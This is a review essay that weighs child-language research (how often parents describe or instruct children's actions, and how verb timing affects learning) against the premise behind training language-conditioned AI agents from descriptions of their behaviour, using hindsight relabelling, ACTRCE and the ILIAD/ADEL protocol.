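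The Tagalog recordings allow a rough comparison with Providence. Twenty caregivers in Metro Manila each spent an hour at home with a child aged two to four, using toys and picture books the researchers had brought. Of the 9,401 utterances with a verb, 29% were imperatives or hortatives (suggestions like "let's go"). The Providence parents used imperatives in 17% of full clauses. The two measures aren't quite the same, but a difference this large probably isn't due to definitions alone. Housework or danger can't explain it either, because the Manila families were playing too.

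Murrinhpatha caregivers often tell a child what to say, using commands that mean "say it", "say it to him" or "say it to her". This kind of instruction hardly figures in the debate about artificial agents. One caregiver, for example, told a girl of two and a half to say to a boy "call out to another person!" In half an hour, 55 of the 108 utterances that this caregiver addressed to the girl contained such a command. With a girl of three, it was 67 of 146.

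This is a counterexample to the idea that caregivers everywhere teach language mainly by describing, because here the instruction itself is the language lesson. But the evidence is about one talkative woman. Another caregiver in the same recordings addressed 17 utterances to her daughter over half an hour, and none was a prompt. Kidd and colleagues stress how much individuals in the community differ, and their Murrinhpatha material covers only two girls in five hours of recordings.

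They also report frequent imperatives in Pitjantjatjara, and cite earlier research that found them particularly frequent in the neighbouring language Warlpiri. Pitjantjatjara adults' utterances to two-year-olds averaged only 1.5 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), compared with 3.3 to four-year-olds. An utterance that short has room for a command such as "Move!" but not for a sentence that says who did what to which object.

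In a controlled experiment, ten adult Qaqet speakers watched a short film and retold the story once to a child and once to an adult. They used more questions, directives and prompts with the children. A storyteller has little practical reason to direct the listener, so the adults were probably trying to hold the children's attention. Some instructions may therefore be meant more to keep a child involved than to get something done.

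In some communities, adults address very little speech of any kind to infants. Bunce and colleagues cite estimates as low as half a minute an hour for children of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. They also cite a study of children under three that found an almost tenfold difference between Chicago and Yucatec Mayan families in Mexico in the share of speech around the child that was meant for the child. According to Kidd and colleagues, adults in many cultures don't regard children as partners in conversation until the children start talking. A parent who thinks this way would see little sense in giving a running commentary on a baby's behaviour.

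Bunce and colleagues sampled random clips from day-long recordings of 69 children, aged between two months and three years. The children were growing up with North American English, British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal (a Mayan language) or Yélî Dnye (a language of Papua New Guinea). In every group, the children heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them. So even children whose parents talk to them a lot could be learning from sentences that neither describe their behaviour nor instruct them.

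Adults in Tseltal and Yélî Dnye communities address relatively little speech to children. The children still reach language milestones at roughly the same ages as children elsewhere, although the amount of speech addressed to them may affect their vocabulary more. Parents' descriptions therefore don't seem to be necessary for learning to talk, though they may speed it up.

The slides compare children learning Chintang, a language of Nepal, with German-speaking children. The number of minutes in which someone spoke to the child was about the same in both groups. The Chintang children, whose mothers were often absent from the recordings, heard more from other adults and other children. On some measures, individual children differed more than the two cultures did. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the world into places where parents chat to babies and places where they don't.

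### Which version of the premise survives

Parents tell children what to do fairly often. In the Providence families, about one in five classified utterances was a request, and this proportion hardly changed between the ages of one and three. Imperatives seem to have been even more common in Manila.

Colas and colleagues could still defend their narrower claim, about commands followed by rewards, but none of these studies tests it. Zaitsu and colleagues coded each utterance separately, so their figures don't show how often a parent said "Put it there" and then "good boy" when the child complied. Someone could find out by checking the recordings for what each parent did after each successful request. The narrower claim may well be true, since parents can hardly praise a child for every one of nearly 100 requests an hour, but neither of the two references in the IMAGINE paper establishes it.

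These counts don't support the other half of the premise, that parents mostly describe what their children are doing, and it looks doubtful at age one. When Sigaud and colleagues later explained why IMAGINE uses descriptions, they kept the phrase "a key component" and left out "rarely". This claim is easier to defend because descriptions can be a key component without being frequent, but for the same reason, counting utterances can't confirm or refute it.

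The evidence supports a more modest claim, that these American parents made statements more often than requests when they played with their young children. The ratio was about 1.8 to 1 at age one and 2.5 to 1 at age three. The parents also asked many questions, and an unknown share of their statements described what the child was doing. A machine whose teacher talked this way would receive plenty of statements, but also an instruction every minute or so.

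## What children learn from speech that follows, accompanies or directs their actions

The second premise of the argument from parents is that describing helps children learn. Research on verbs tests this most closely, because an adult can say a verb before, during or after the action it names. A mother might say "roll" to get her son to roll a ball, while he is rolling it, or after it has stopped. Instructions mostly come before the action and descriptions of behaviour during or after it, so any difference in how well children learn verbs at these times is some evidence about the two kinds of speech.

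### Before, during or after the action

Tomasello and Kruger (1992), in *Joint attention on actions*, observed 24 children with their mothers at 15 and 21 months. Over 60% of the mothers' verbs referred to impending actions, which the mother wanted or expected the child to perform. The mothers used verbs less often for actions in progress or just completed. Colas and colleagues cite a book by the same Tomasello for their claim about parents.

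Some of the 60% must have been predictions or announcements rather than instructions. A father who sees his daughter wobbling on a chair and says "You're going to fall!" expects her to fall but doesn't want her to, and his verb would still count as impending. Such cases were probably a minority, since adults have more reason to talk about what a toddler should do next than to predict what the toddler will do.

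The children most often showed that they understood a verb when they heard it before the action. This is weak evidence about learning, because a child who hears "Roll it" can show understanding by rolling the ball, whereas a child who has just rolled it has no obvious way to respond to "You rolled it." The correlations with vocabulary are more informative. Children whose mothers used more verbs for actions about to happen tended to know more verbs at 21 months, as did children whose mothers used more verbs for completed actions. Verbs for actions in progress showed no such correlation.

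Tomasello and Kruger then taught a made-up verb to 48 two-year-olds, who heard it before, during or just after the action it named. The children learned to say the verb best when they heard it before the action. They learned to understand it equally well when they heard it before or just after. Hearing it during the action gave no advantage for saying or understanding it.

For teaching a machine, the result on understanding matters more, because a language-conditioned agent must act on words but doesn't need to produce them. IMAGINE receives its descriptions after it has acted, which is one of the two times that worked equally well for the children. The experiment therefore supports descriptions given after the act more than the 60% figure suggests, but it doesn't support descriptions given during the act.

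Horvath and Arunachalam (2019), in *Optimal Contexts for Verb Learning*, suggest that hearing a verb before the event helps children because they know to look out for the event and so don't miss it. This matters for a verb like "throw" because a throw is over in a moment, while a ball stays in view as someone names it. They also point out that a single scene contains several events. In a game of catch, people are throwing, catching and playing, and a child who hears one new verb has to work out which of these it names.

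The best time for a child to hear a verb may depend on the kind of action it describes. According to Horvath and Arunachalam's summary of a 1997 paper by Ambalu, Chiat and Pring, *When is it best to hear a verb?*, children learned manner verbs, which describe how something happens, best when they heard them before or during the event. They learned result verbs, which name a change of state, best when they heard them afterwards. Singing looks much the same throughout, but the change that "open" refers to is clearest once the door is open.

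If that pattern is right, describing may be the better way to teach many of the sentences people want agents to learn. Someone who wants the red door open usually cares that it ends up open, not how the agent moves. A description such as "You opened the red door" comes when the agent can see the open door.

The pattern may not be reliable, however. Abbot-Smith, Imai and colleagues (2017), in *The role of timing and prototypical causality*, taught new verbs to English children aged three and five and found that naming an action when it was completed did not help them learn. The children also had more trouble learning verbs for actions with a result than for longer actions without one. The results were sudden changes of location, which the researchers suspect were less eye-catching than the longer actions. On their account, how visible an action is may matter more than whether it has a result.

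Descriptions also give the child grammatical clues that commands lack. Horvath and Arunachalam describe an experiment in which preschoolers saw a girl throw a ball to a boy. Those who heard "The girl is gorping the ball" were more likely to think that "gorp" meant "throw" than those who heard that the boy was gorping it. Preschoolers also take "-ing" to mean that an action is under way and "-ed" to mean that it is complete. An imperative has no stated subject and neither of these endings, so "Gorp the ball" leaves the child to infer who does the gorping and whether it has an end.

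The advantage of a full sentence may be small in practice. Two-year-olds learn a new verb more easily from "The boy is gorping the balloon" than from "He is gorping it", because the nouns give them more information than the pronouns. Parents describing a child's behaviour generally begin with "you" and often end with "it", so the full sentence helps the child less than it could.

### Doing the action oneself

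Children may learn a verb better when they perform the action themselves. *Parent-Reported Relations Between Vocabulary and Motor Development in Infancy* (Frewin, Gerson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gampe, Brauer and Daum taught children a new verb for a new way of moving. Some children watched the experimenter demonstrate the movement twice, while others watched once and then did it themselves. Three-year-olds learned the verb either way, but two-year-olds learned it only if they had performed the action.

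Frewin and colleagues surveyed the caregivers of 83 infants aged 6 to 24 months and found that motor development was more closely associated with how many verbs an infant understood than with how many nouns. This fits the experiment, but the survey can't show whether motor development leads to understanding verbs or the reverse, and the same caregiver reported both measures.

An article on BOLD, a website about research on learning, reports that toddlers learn new verbs faster when they hear them just before they act. In its example, a parent says "loading" just before a toddler loads an object onto a toy car. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to talk to a learner about its own actions, but it doesn't favour describing over instructing. A well-timed announcement and an instruction that the child follows, such as "Load the car", would both let the child hear the verb just before acting.

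Children may listen less carefully when they are busy doing something, which might also explain why Tomasello and Kruger found no advantage for verbs said during the action. Horvath and Arunachalam say it is an open question how well children attend to language while they act, and they recommend that experiments on timing also vary whether the child performs or watches the action.

### Do mothers prompt actions or comment on them?

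Thirty years after Tomasello and Kruger, Kelsey West and others seemed to find the opposite pattern. *Mothers talk about infants' actions* (2022) reported that about half of mothers' verbs matched exactly what the infant was doing, and that mothers were mostly commenting on actions rather than prompting them. According to Frewin and colleagues, West's team recorded mothers and infants at home and looked at what the infant did shortly before and after each verb. The match was precise if, for example, the mother said "kick" and the infant kicked a ball, and imprecise if she said "go get the car" and the infant fetched something else.

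A follow-up study, *"Go, go, go!" Mothers' verbs align with infants' locomotion* (West, Saleh and colleagues, 2023), focused on verbs for moving around, such as "go", "come" and "bring". The researchers filmed 48 infants in New York for one or two hours each as their mothers went about their routines. The infants were split equally between 13-month-old crawlers, 13-month-old walkers and 18-month-old walkers. In 80% of the cases where one of these verbs coincided with movement, the infant had started moving before the mother spoke.

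The comparison of crawlers and walkers suggests that the infants' movement prompted their mothers to use these verbs. At 13 months, walkers heard about 29 of the verbs an hour and crawlers about 19, although their mothers spoke to them about equally often overall. When they were moving, crawlers heard the verbs as often as walkers did. They heard fewer in total because they moved only 7% of the time, compared with 20% for walkers.

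Tomasello and Kruger found that mothers mostly talk about what a child is going to do, while West and colleagues found that they mostly comment on what the child is already doing. Both can be right because the percentages have different denominators. Tomasello and Kruger's 60% is a share of all the mothers' verbs, whereas West and colleagues' 80% is a share of only the verbs that coincided with movement, so "Come here" isn't counted if the infant stays put.

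Their averages give a rough idea of how many verbs this leaves out. The infants heard about 61 locomotor verbs an hour while moving and 20 an hour while still. Since they moved for about 16% of the time, they heard roughly 10 verbs while moving and 17 while still in each hour of recording. Nearly two thirds of the verbs were therefore said while the infant was still. Sometimes the infant then set off, and those cases belong to the remaining 20%. Many of the other verbs were presumably in requests that the infant ignored, or in talk about past and future trips. Tomasello and Kruger would have counted the ignored requests as impending.

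West and colleagues also left some instructions out of their coding, because they excluded prohibitions, such as "don't go into the kitchen!", and the slang "c'mon", which a mother would often use to get an infant moving. This suited their aim of finding out when infants hear verbs that match their movements, but a count of how often mothers instruct would need to include these utterances.

In this research, a mother's speech counts as "commenting" if the infant moved first, even if she didn't make a statement. The "Go, go, go!" in the title is an imperative, and a mother who shouts it to an infant already toddling across the room is urging him on. *Verbs in Mothers' Input to Six-Month-Olds* (Nomikou, Koke and Rohlfing, 2017), a study that filmed mothers in Germany changing their babies' nappies, describes an even clearer case. A baby has put his clothes in his mouth, and his mother pulls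 them away and tells him not to. The paper presents this as an example of a mother commenting on her infant's action. Her verb follows his action, but she is plainly ordering him to stop.

In the reverse case, one of the same mothers said "Alles bitte einmal anheben", roughly "Please lift everything up", while she lifted her baby herself. The sentence sounds like a request, but she wasn't waiting for her six-month-old to comply. The baby heard the verb while feeling the lifting, much as if the mother had described what was happening.

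The child's age also matters. Meng, Horsfall-Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Multimodal Verb Input in English*, analysed six minutes of play in a laboratory playroom for each of 25 mother-infant pairs, when the infant was 13 months old and again at 22 months. Twelve of the infants were deaf or hard of hearing. Among the 13 with typical hearing, about two thirds of the mothers' verbs accompanied a relevant action by the mother or the infant. The share of these verbs that followed an action by the infant alone fell from 42% at 13 months to 29% at 22 months.

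The mothers also changed how they talked about the infants' actions. At 13 months they more often named the action itself, such as saying "dance" while the infant danced. At 22 months they more often said something related, such as asking "are you talking to Nana?" when the infant picked up a toy telephone. Plain descriptions of behaviour therefore seem to become rarer during the second year, just as children become able to carry out more instructions. That would help to explain why West's team, whose infants were 13 and 18 months old, saw more commentary than Tomasello and Kruger, who also observed 21-month-olds. Meng and colleagues can't show whether prompts replaced descriptions, because they didn't code what the infants did after each verb.

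When mothers paired a verb with an action, more than half the time the action was their own, such as stirring pretend eggs while saying "stir". An infant can learn from this, but has to connect the word with someone else's movements. The mothers of the deaf and hard-of-hearing infants paired 79% of their verbs with an action, compared with 66% for the other mothers, perhaps to make up for what their children couldn't hear.

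The setting may make a difference too. Rodrigo, Muñetón-Ayala and de Vega (2020), in *Exploring the Co-occurrence of Manual Verbs and Actions in Early Mother-Child Communication*, filmed eight Spanish mothers and children during play, baths and dinner, for 27 hours in all. They recorded when each person said a verb for a hand action, such as "comb" or "pick up", and when either performed the action. The verb and the action started at the same instant in only 8% of the matched cases. Over a whole evening, the verb seems to have come before the action about as often as after it. These figures include the mothers' own actions, so they too are only indirect evidence about how often mothers instruct.

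### Following attention and redirecting it

The timing of a word may matter less than whether the child is already attending to what it refers to. In *Joint attention and early language*, Tomasello and Farrar (1986) filmed 24 children at 15 and 21 months with their mothers and picked out the episodes in which mother and child were attending to the same thing, such as a toy. During these episodes, both talked more, and the mothers used shorter sentences and made more comments. Children had larger vocabularies at 21 months if their mothers more often referred to objects the child was already attending to, and smaller ones if their mothers more often tried to redirect them to another object. Nothing measured outside these episodes was related to the children's language.

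The child's temperament could explain these correlations by affecting both the mother's style and the child's vocabulary. A child who stays interested in one toy is easy to follow, and a child who loses interest quickly will get more redirection. Tomasello and Farrar therefore ran an experiment in which an adult tried to teach new words to ten children aged 17 months. The children learned the names of objects they were already attending to better than names the adult used while trying to redirect their attention. The experiment was small, but it shows that attention itself affects learning, at least for the names of objects.

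This creates a problem for any comparison of mothers who describe with mothers who direct. Suppose a girl is rolling a ball. "You're rolling the ball" and "Roll it to me" both follow her attention, although only the first is a description. "Put that down and get the doll" redirects her attention, and a statement such as "There's a doll over here" can do so too. But a description of what she is already doing follows her attention almost by definition, while an instruction may or may not. Children of descriptive mothers could therefore learn more words than children of directive mothers even if instructions taught words just as well once the child was attending.

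Earlier research had linked slow vocabulary growth to mothers' use of prescriptives, utterances that tell the child what to do. In *Directive interactions and early vocabulary development*, Akhtar, Dunham and Dunham (1991) noted that mothers mostly use prescriptives to redirect a child to a different object or activity. They separated these from prescriptives that followed the child's focus of attention, and concluded that the second kind could benefit later vocabulary. For example, a mother might tell a girl what to do with the ball in her hands, or tell her to leave it alone. A study that counts both as "directive" will mix a possible benefit with a possible harm.

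Other researchers have also defended directives. In 1983, Barnes and others reported that two-year-olds in Bristol progressed faster in language when adults addressed more directives to them. In 1992, Julian Pine re-evaluated "the stereotype of the directive mother", the idea that mothers who give many directives are intrusive and pay little attention to what interests the child.

The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes a study of 13-month-olds by Eric Walle, a psychologist at the University of California, Merced. Half the infants could already walk, and parents ticked which of 396 words their baby understood. Crawlers whose parents directed them to play with objects had larger vocabularies than other crawlers. Walkers showed no such benefit, perhaps because they could reach interesting objects without help. Walle recommends directions that build on what has caught the baby's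 attention, such as "push it, push it here" when the baby is already handling a toy.

Walle bases his advice on two correlational studies, each with fewer than 75 babies. He had earlier found that walkers knew more words than crawlers of the same age, but in the newer research the two groups knew about the same number. A result that appears in only half of a small sample could easily be chance. Still, the result is consistent with Akhtar and colleagues' finding that instructions can go with faster vocabulary growth when they concern something the child already cares about.

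### Responsive parents

Responsiveness is psychologists' term for how promptly and appropriately a parent reacts to what a child does. In 2001 Catherine Tamis-LeMonda, who also worked on West's studies, and her colleagues reported that mothers' responsiveness when their infants were 9 and 13 months old predicted the children's later language. A 2019 meta-analysis by Sheri Madigan and others found a correlation of about 0.27 between sensitive, responsive parenting and children's language. This is a modest relationship, which explains less than a tenth of the variation in children's language.

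Nomikou and colleagues describe two ways in which responsiveness might help. Replies that fit what the child is doing make language part of a shared activity, and quick replies let the child hear the word close to the event. They found evidence of the second in the nappy changes. Fourteen of the mothers later filled in a questionnaire about their children's vocabulary at 24 months. Children whose mothers had coordinated verbs with actions more closely at six months tended to be able to say more verbs. With only fourteen families, one or two talkative children could have strongly influenced the result.

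Colas and colleagues could reasonably cite this research as support for teaching that responds to the learner, but it doesn't separate the effect of descriptions from that of other responses. Tamis-LeMonda's team counted prompts to play among a mother's responses, alongside descriptions and questions. A mother who says "Give teddy a drink" when her infant holds out a toy cup is both responding to him and instructing him. To isolate the effect of descriptions, researchers would have to compare parents who were equally responsive but differed in how much they described.

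Akhtar and Gernsbacher (2007), in *Joint Attention and Vocabulary Development*, point out that children can learn words without shared attention, that shared attention varies between cultures, and that it sometimes occurs without much word learning. Talking about what a child is attending to probably makes a word easier to learn on that occasion, but children who hear less of this talk may still learn the word.

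### Words and skills

Most of the evidence for the premise is correlational, and children could be influencing how their parents speak. An infant who knows many words gives a parent more to respond to. Parents who love talking may also pass that trait to their children through genes as well as conversation. The experiments are better evidence of cause, but they compare speech at different moments or about different objects of attention. None compared children given months of descriptions with children given months of instructions.

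These studies also measure only what children learn about words, not whether children whose parents describe their behaviour get better at doing things. They might get better, for instance because knowing the word "stack" makes it easier for a child to repeat an action that worked, but measuring vocabulary wouldn't show whether they had.

If anything, West and colleagues' findings suggest that the infants' new skill influenced their mothers' speech. The infants who learned to walk went further and more often, and their mothers then used more verbs for walking and fetching. This points to a limit on what behaviour descriptions can teach, since a father can't tell his daughter "You climbed the stairs" until she has climbed them. Before then, he can ask her to try, and he can hold her hand while she does.

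A behaviour description may still teach a child what to call something she did by accident, so that she can aim for it next time. That is close to what Colas and colleagues want for their agents. Such descriptions work best for learners that try many things unprompted, as toddlers do. But if a child never thinks of trying the stairs, her father can't describe her doing it.

### Commands that children learn to give themselves

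The Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Alexander Luria thought that instructions teach children self-control, which is more general than any particular word or skill. Vygotsky held that children first exercise the higher mental abilities with another person and only later alone, and self-control was one of his and Luria's main examples. At first an adult gives an instruction and the child follows it. Later the child gives the instructions too, first out loud and eventually silently. A boy whose parents have often told him "Don't touch" may reach for the stove, say "no, no" to himself and pull his hand back.

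Young children talk to themselves a great deal. Jean Piaget called this egocentric speech and thought it faded as children became better at taking account of other people. Vygotsky argued in *Thinking and Speech*, published in 1934, that it instead goes inward and becomes verbal thought. His evidence came from experiments in which he and his colleagues put obstacles in children's way, such as leaving out a coloured pencil needed for a drawing. The children then talked to themselves much more, and some talked their way to a solution, such as using another colour. This increase would be hard to explain if such talk were only a by-product of immaturity.

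Luria tried to trace how speech comes to control children's actions. He gave children a rubber bulb and told them when to squeeze it and when to stop. Children of about two could start on command but found it hard to stop, and a command not to squeeze could even make them squeeze again. At three or four, children did better if they said "Go!" aloud at each signal. But when they had to say "Don't squeeze" to themselves, they often squeezed anyway, as if speaking set off the movement whatever the words meant. They reliably acted on the meaning only at about five, and by then they no longer needed to speak aloud.

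Later research has not supported these stages well. In 1970 Miller, Shelton and Flavell tested young American children on a similar task and didn't find that speaking aloud improved their control as Luria described. The general claim that children learn to direct themselves by taking over other people's directions doesn't depend on the exact ages or the rubber-bulb task. But it is much harder to test, because children whose parents rarely gave orders might still learn self-control from siblings or games with rules, or develop it as they grow older.

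If Vygotsky and Luria are even partly right, instructions have a use that the case for descriptions leaves out. A child who has followed thousands of requests has practised turning sentences into actions, and can do the same with sentences of her own. A child who had only heard descriptions of what she had already done would know what many words referred to, but would have had much less practice in using them to guide what she does next.

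Vygotsky also described a route to self-direction that begins with descriptions. He observed that small children often draw first and then say what the drawing is. When they are older they name it halfway through, and later still they say what they will draw before they start. The words "a house" at first describe a finished drawing and later serve as a plan for one. On this account, children can move from describing what they have done to instructing themselves without anybody giving an order, as long as they start to say the words before they act.

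## How an agent learns from descriptions of its own behaviour

The third premise of the argument from parents is that artificial agents can learn from descriptions. In the usual method, a phrase such as "pick up the blue key" can first describe what an agent has just done and later serve as its instruction. This resembles Vygotsky's account of how children come to plan their drawings.

### Relabelling a failed attempt

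The method is hindsight relabelling, and it has four steps:

1. A person asks the agent for a goal g, such as "open the red door".
2. The agent acts and produces a trajectory e, in which it turns left, walks three steps and picks up the blue key.
3. A teacher who has watched supplies a description d, "You picked up the blue key."
4. The agent stores the pair (d, e) as a correct example of how to carry out d.

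The attempt failed to open the door, but it succeeded as a way of picking up the key. Changing the label afterwards is legitimate because the agent's goal doesn't affect what its actions do in the room, so the same steps would have got it the key if someone had asked for the key from the start.

An agent can learn from the stored pair by imitation or by reinforcement. In imitation, it treats its own trajectory as a demonstration and makes the recorded actions more probable when it receives d, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s, d) over the steps in e. This needs no reward, but the agent also learns to repeat any detour it took. In reinforcement learning, the agent replays e as though d had been the goal, and receives a reward when it picks up the key. It can then improve on the original route, because discounting makes a quicker route worth more.

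Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) made the reinforcement learning version well known in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, which compares it to learning ice hockey. A player's shot passes to the right of the net. An ordinary learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed, but the player could also conclude that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Their simplest test is a row of switches. The agent flips one switch at a time to match a target pattern, and the only feedback is whether the whole row matches. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent will practically never match the target. A standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 switches. When it also replayed each attempt as if the pattern it ended on had been the goal, it solved the task for up to 50. The replayed goals also became harder by themselves during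 training, because a better agent ends its attempts in states that a random agent rarely reaches.

### From goal states to sentences

Hindsight experience replay uses no language. Its goals are states, such as the position of a puck, and a program can read off which position the puck reached. States work badly for a goal such as walking up to a torch, because the agent can arrive from many directions and end up with many different camera images. A single sentence can describe what all those images have in common.

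Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, therefore had a teacher name the goal that the agent had reached. The agent moved around in the video game Doom, and the teacher was a program that read the game's internal state. In their example, the agent hears "Go to the armor" but walks to a blue torch, and the teacher responds with "Go to blue torch". The agent replaces the original goal with that sentence and gives itself a reward of 1. The teacher's sentence is a hindsight instruction, so it counts as a behaviour description although it is worded as a command.

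In a room with seven objects, the agent reached the requested one in 80% of trials, against 8% for an agent that learned only from rewards for the original goals. When the instruction joined two targets with "and", the figures were 97% and about 12%. To test how much the words contributed, Chan and colleagues replaced each sentence with an arbitrary code that shared nothing with the codes for other sentences. The codes worked as well as the words for single targets, but success with joined targets fell from 97% to 24%. An agent that received words could carry out 83% of the joined instructions it had never met in training. Relabelling turned failures into examples, and shared words such as "blue" and "torch" let each example help the agent learn other goals. These figures average only two training runs, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

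The agent also needed examples of failure. A second teacher named a goal that the agent had not reached, and the agent stored the attempt with no reward. Without such examples, a learner that estimates how well each action serves each goal could rate every action as successful for every goal.

The agent learned about as well when the teacher spoke only during the first 1% of training. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to use human teachers, but the game kept rewarding the agent for reaching the requested object after the teacher stopped talking. The descriptions may have helped mainly by getting the agent to the point where it sometimes earned that reward.

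Robotics researchers now combine relabelling with group-based training, which produces no learning when every attempt in a group fails. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabelling when a robot's attempts at an instruction earn a low average reward. A vision-language model takes the video of one attempt and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction that fits what the robot did. The algorithm then rescores all the attempts in the group under the new instruction.

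Suppose all eight attempts to open the red door fail, but the robot picks up the blue key in three of them. Under "open the red door", every advantage is zero. Under "pick up the blue key", the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the three successful attempts each get an advantage of about +1.3 and the other five each get about −0.8. All eight attempts then contribute, and the five that missed the key serve as the examples of failure that Chan and colleagues found necessary. All eight need the same new instruction, because an advantage compares attempts with one another and would be meaningless if their goals differed.

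### A hundred possible outcomes

Descriptions give an untrained agent more to learn from than rewards do. Suppose there are 100 things the agent could bring about in the room, and before training each attempt produces one of them at random. Each time, a person asks for one of the 100. If the agent is only rewarded for doing what the person asked, about one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each failure rules out a single behaviour for a single goal. If a teacher describes what the agent did on every attempt, 100 attempts give it 100 labelled examples, which cover about 63 different outcomes because some repeat.

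An agent acting at random would need about 520 attempts to hear a description of every outcome at least once, and about 52,000 to earn a reward at least once for every goal. A sensible agent learning from rewards wouldn't repeat a behaviour that had already failed for the same goal, so it would need about 50 attempts per goal, or 5,000 in all. An agent learning from a teacher's descriptions would need only 100 if it avoided repeats too.

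The advantage depends on people wanting the agent to do many different things. If they only ever ask for the red door, the agent waits just as long for its first example whether a teacher describes its attempts or a program rewards them. The other 99 descriptions help only if what the agent learns from them carries over to the door. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that training on many goals was sometimes easier than training on one, even when only one mattered, which shows that such learning can carry over.

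The example also works only if the agent can reach every outcome by chance, and often it can't. Suppose opening the red door takes one exact sequence of ten actions, with four actions to choose from at each step. An agent acting at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. Until then nobody can truthfully say "You opened the red door", so describing the agent's behaviour can't produce an example of it. The father in the earlier example had the same problem with his daughter and the stairs.

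Andrychowicz and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. At first the arm couldn't learn the task because it hardly ever grasped the box by accident. They therefore started half of the training attempts with the box already in its grip. They later discovered that the arm could learn without this help if some of the target points were on the table. Presumably, the arm learned to move the box along the table and built on that to learn lifting.

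Learning easier outcomes can therefore lead to harder ones. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and reach the door is more likely to open the door by accident. An agent can also combine words it has learned separately. If it learned "open" from a grey door and "red" from a red ball, it may open the red door the first time someone asks. But both depend on behaviour the agent has already produced, which is one reason some researchers build agents that choose their own goals to practise.

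### Learning from descriptions alone

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the agent could always learn from a reward too. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol without one, called ILIAD. The agent, which understands no language at the start, receives a request and acts on it, and a teacher gives a single description of what it did. The agent never receives a demonstration, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded.

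The protocol represents the teacher as a probability distribution P(d | e), the chance that the teacher will describe trajectory e with the words d. This allows for people describing the same walk in different ways. The teacher must also be consistent, meaning that they describe each trajectory in the words people would use to request it. The description "You moved four metres north-east" won't help an agent whose users say "Go to the kitchen", even if it is true.

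To carry out a sentence d, the agent needs to know which trajectories a person who says d is likely to want. By Bayes' rule,

P(e | d) ∝ P(e) × P(d | e).

The teacher supplies the last term by describing what the agent does. The agent doesn't know P(e), the share of all requests that call for trajectory e. If most people ask for the kitchen, the agent should spend most of its time on routes to the kitchen, because descriptions of the other rooms will rarely be useful. But it can't tell that people are asking for the kitchen until it understands some of what they say.

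The algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues built for this problem, ADEL, improves both estimates together. At each attempt it draws a trajectory from the mixture

λ × P(e | exploration) + (1 − λ) × P(e | request).

The exploration part does not depend on the request. It comes from a program or a set of recordings that supplies sensible behaviour without labels, such as routes through a house that avoid collisions and don't go in circles. The other part is the agent's best attempt at what the person asked. The teacher describes the resulting trajectory, the agent adds the description and trajectory to its collection, and it trains by imitation on everything collected so far. In the basic version, λ then shrinks, so the agent relies on exploration at first and gradually shifts to attempting the requests.

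Suppose an agent can go only to the kitchen or the pantry. People want the kitchen 90% of the time, but they use the wrong word for either room 20% of the time, and so does the teacher. The untrained agent goes to each room half the time. If it collects plenty of descriptions before each round of training, the paper's update rule raises its share of trips to the kitchen from 50% to 64%, then 73%, then 78%, and eventually to the correct 90%. The agent learns which room is more popular without being told, because "kitchen" comes up more often in requests than in descriptions of what it does.

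Nguyen and colleagues prove that this process converges. After t rounds of training, the average of the agent's estimates of P(e) differs from the truth by at most

(1/σ) × √(2 ln A / t),

where A is the number of actions available. The number σ measures how well the descriptions tell the actions apart. In the kitchen example it is 0.6. If people used the two words at random it would be 0, and the bound would become infinite, since no amount of listening could then reveal which room they wanted. Once the agent has a good estimate of P(e), one more round of training gives it a nearly optimal policy.

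The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm. Going from a hundred actions to a million multiplies the bound by about 1.7. But the bound is stated in rounds of training, and the proof assumes the agent can collect unlimited descriptions in each round, so it doesn't limit how many descriptions the teacher has to give.

The other assumptions are also strong. The agent makes a single decision per request, or fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start. The teacher is perfectly consistent, and the policy is flexible enough to represent the right answer. The agent also begins by choosing uniformly among all its actions, so it is certain to try each one eventually. This removes the problem most likely to affect a real robot, which is that random actions may never produce some outcomes.

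### Descriptions against demonstrations and rewards

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In the first, the agent moves through photographs of real houses by following a request. It might be asked, for example, to walk through the hallway, turn right and stop in a doorway. The requests average 26 words, and the agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the right place. In the second task, the agent edits a word by writing a regular expression, a pattern that programmers use to find and replace text. If asked to "replace all n with c" in "embolden", it should produce "emboldec".

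They compared descriptions with imitation learning, in which the teacher shows the correct action at every point the agent visits, and with two kinds of reward. One reward indicated only whether the agent had succeeded, and the other measured how close it had come. The table shows success on new requests and how many teacher responses the agent needed to reach a fixed success rate in validation (30% in navigation, 85% in word editing).

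| Feedback | Navigation: success | Navigation: responses needed | Word editing: success | Word editing: responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Reward for success | 20.5% | never reached | 0.0% | never reached |
| Reward for closeness | 11.3% | never reached | 0.0% | never reached |

Descriptions did almost as well as demonstrations and far better than rewards. This is good evidence for the third premise, because the agent started without any language and learned only from descriptions. However, descriptions needed about nine times as many responses as demonstrations in navigation and five times as many in word editing, because a description usually labels a wrong route instead of showing the agent the right one.

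A demonstration can take a teacher more or less effort than a sentence, so Nguyen and colleagues don't conclude that demonstrations are less work. In the word-editing task, a teacher has to know how to write regular expressions to give a demonstration, but only has to look at some words before and after editing to give a description. A single pair of words isn't always enough, because someone who sees "embolden" become "emboldec" might reasonably say that the agent replaced the last letter with c. The teacher therefore looked at several words that the agent had edited with the same expression. If "now" also became "cow", the agent must be replacing every n with c.

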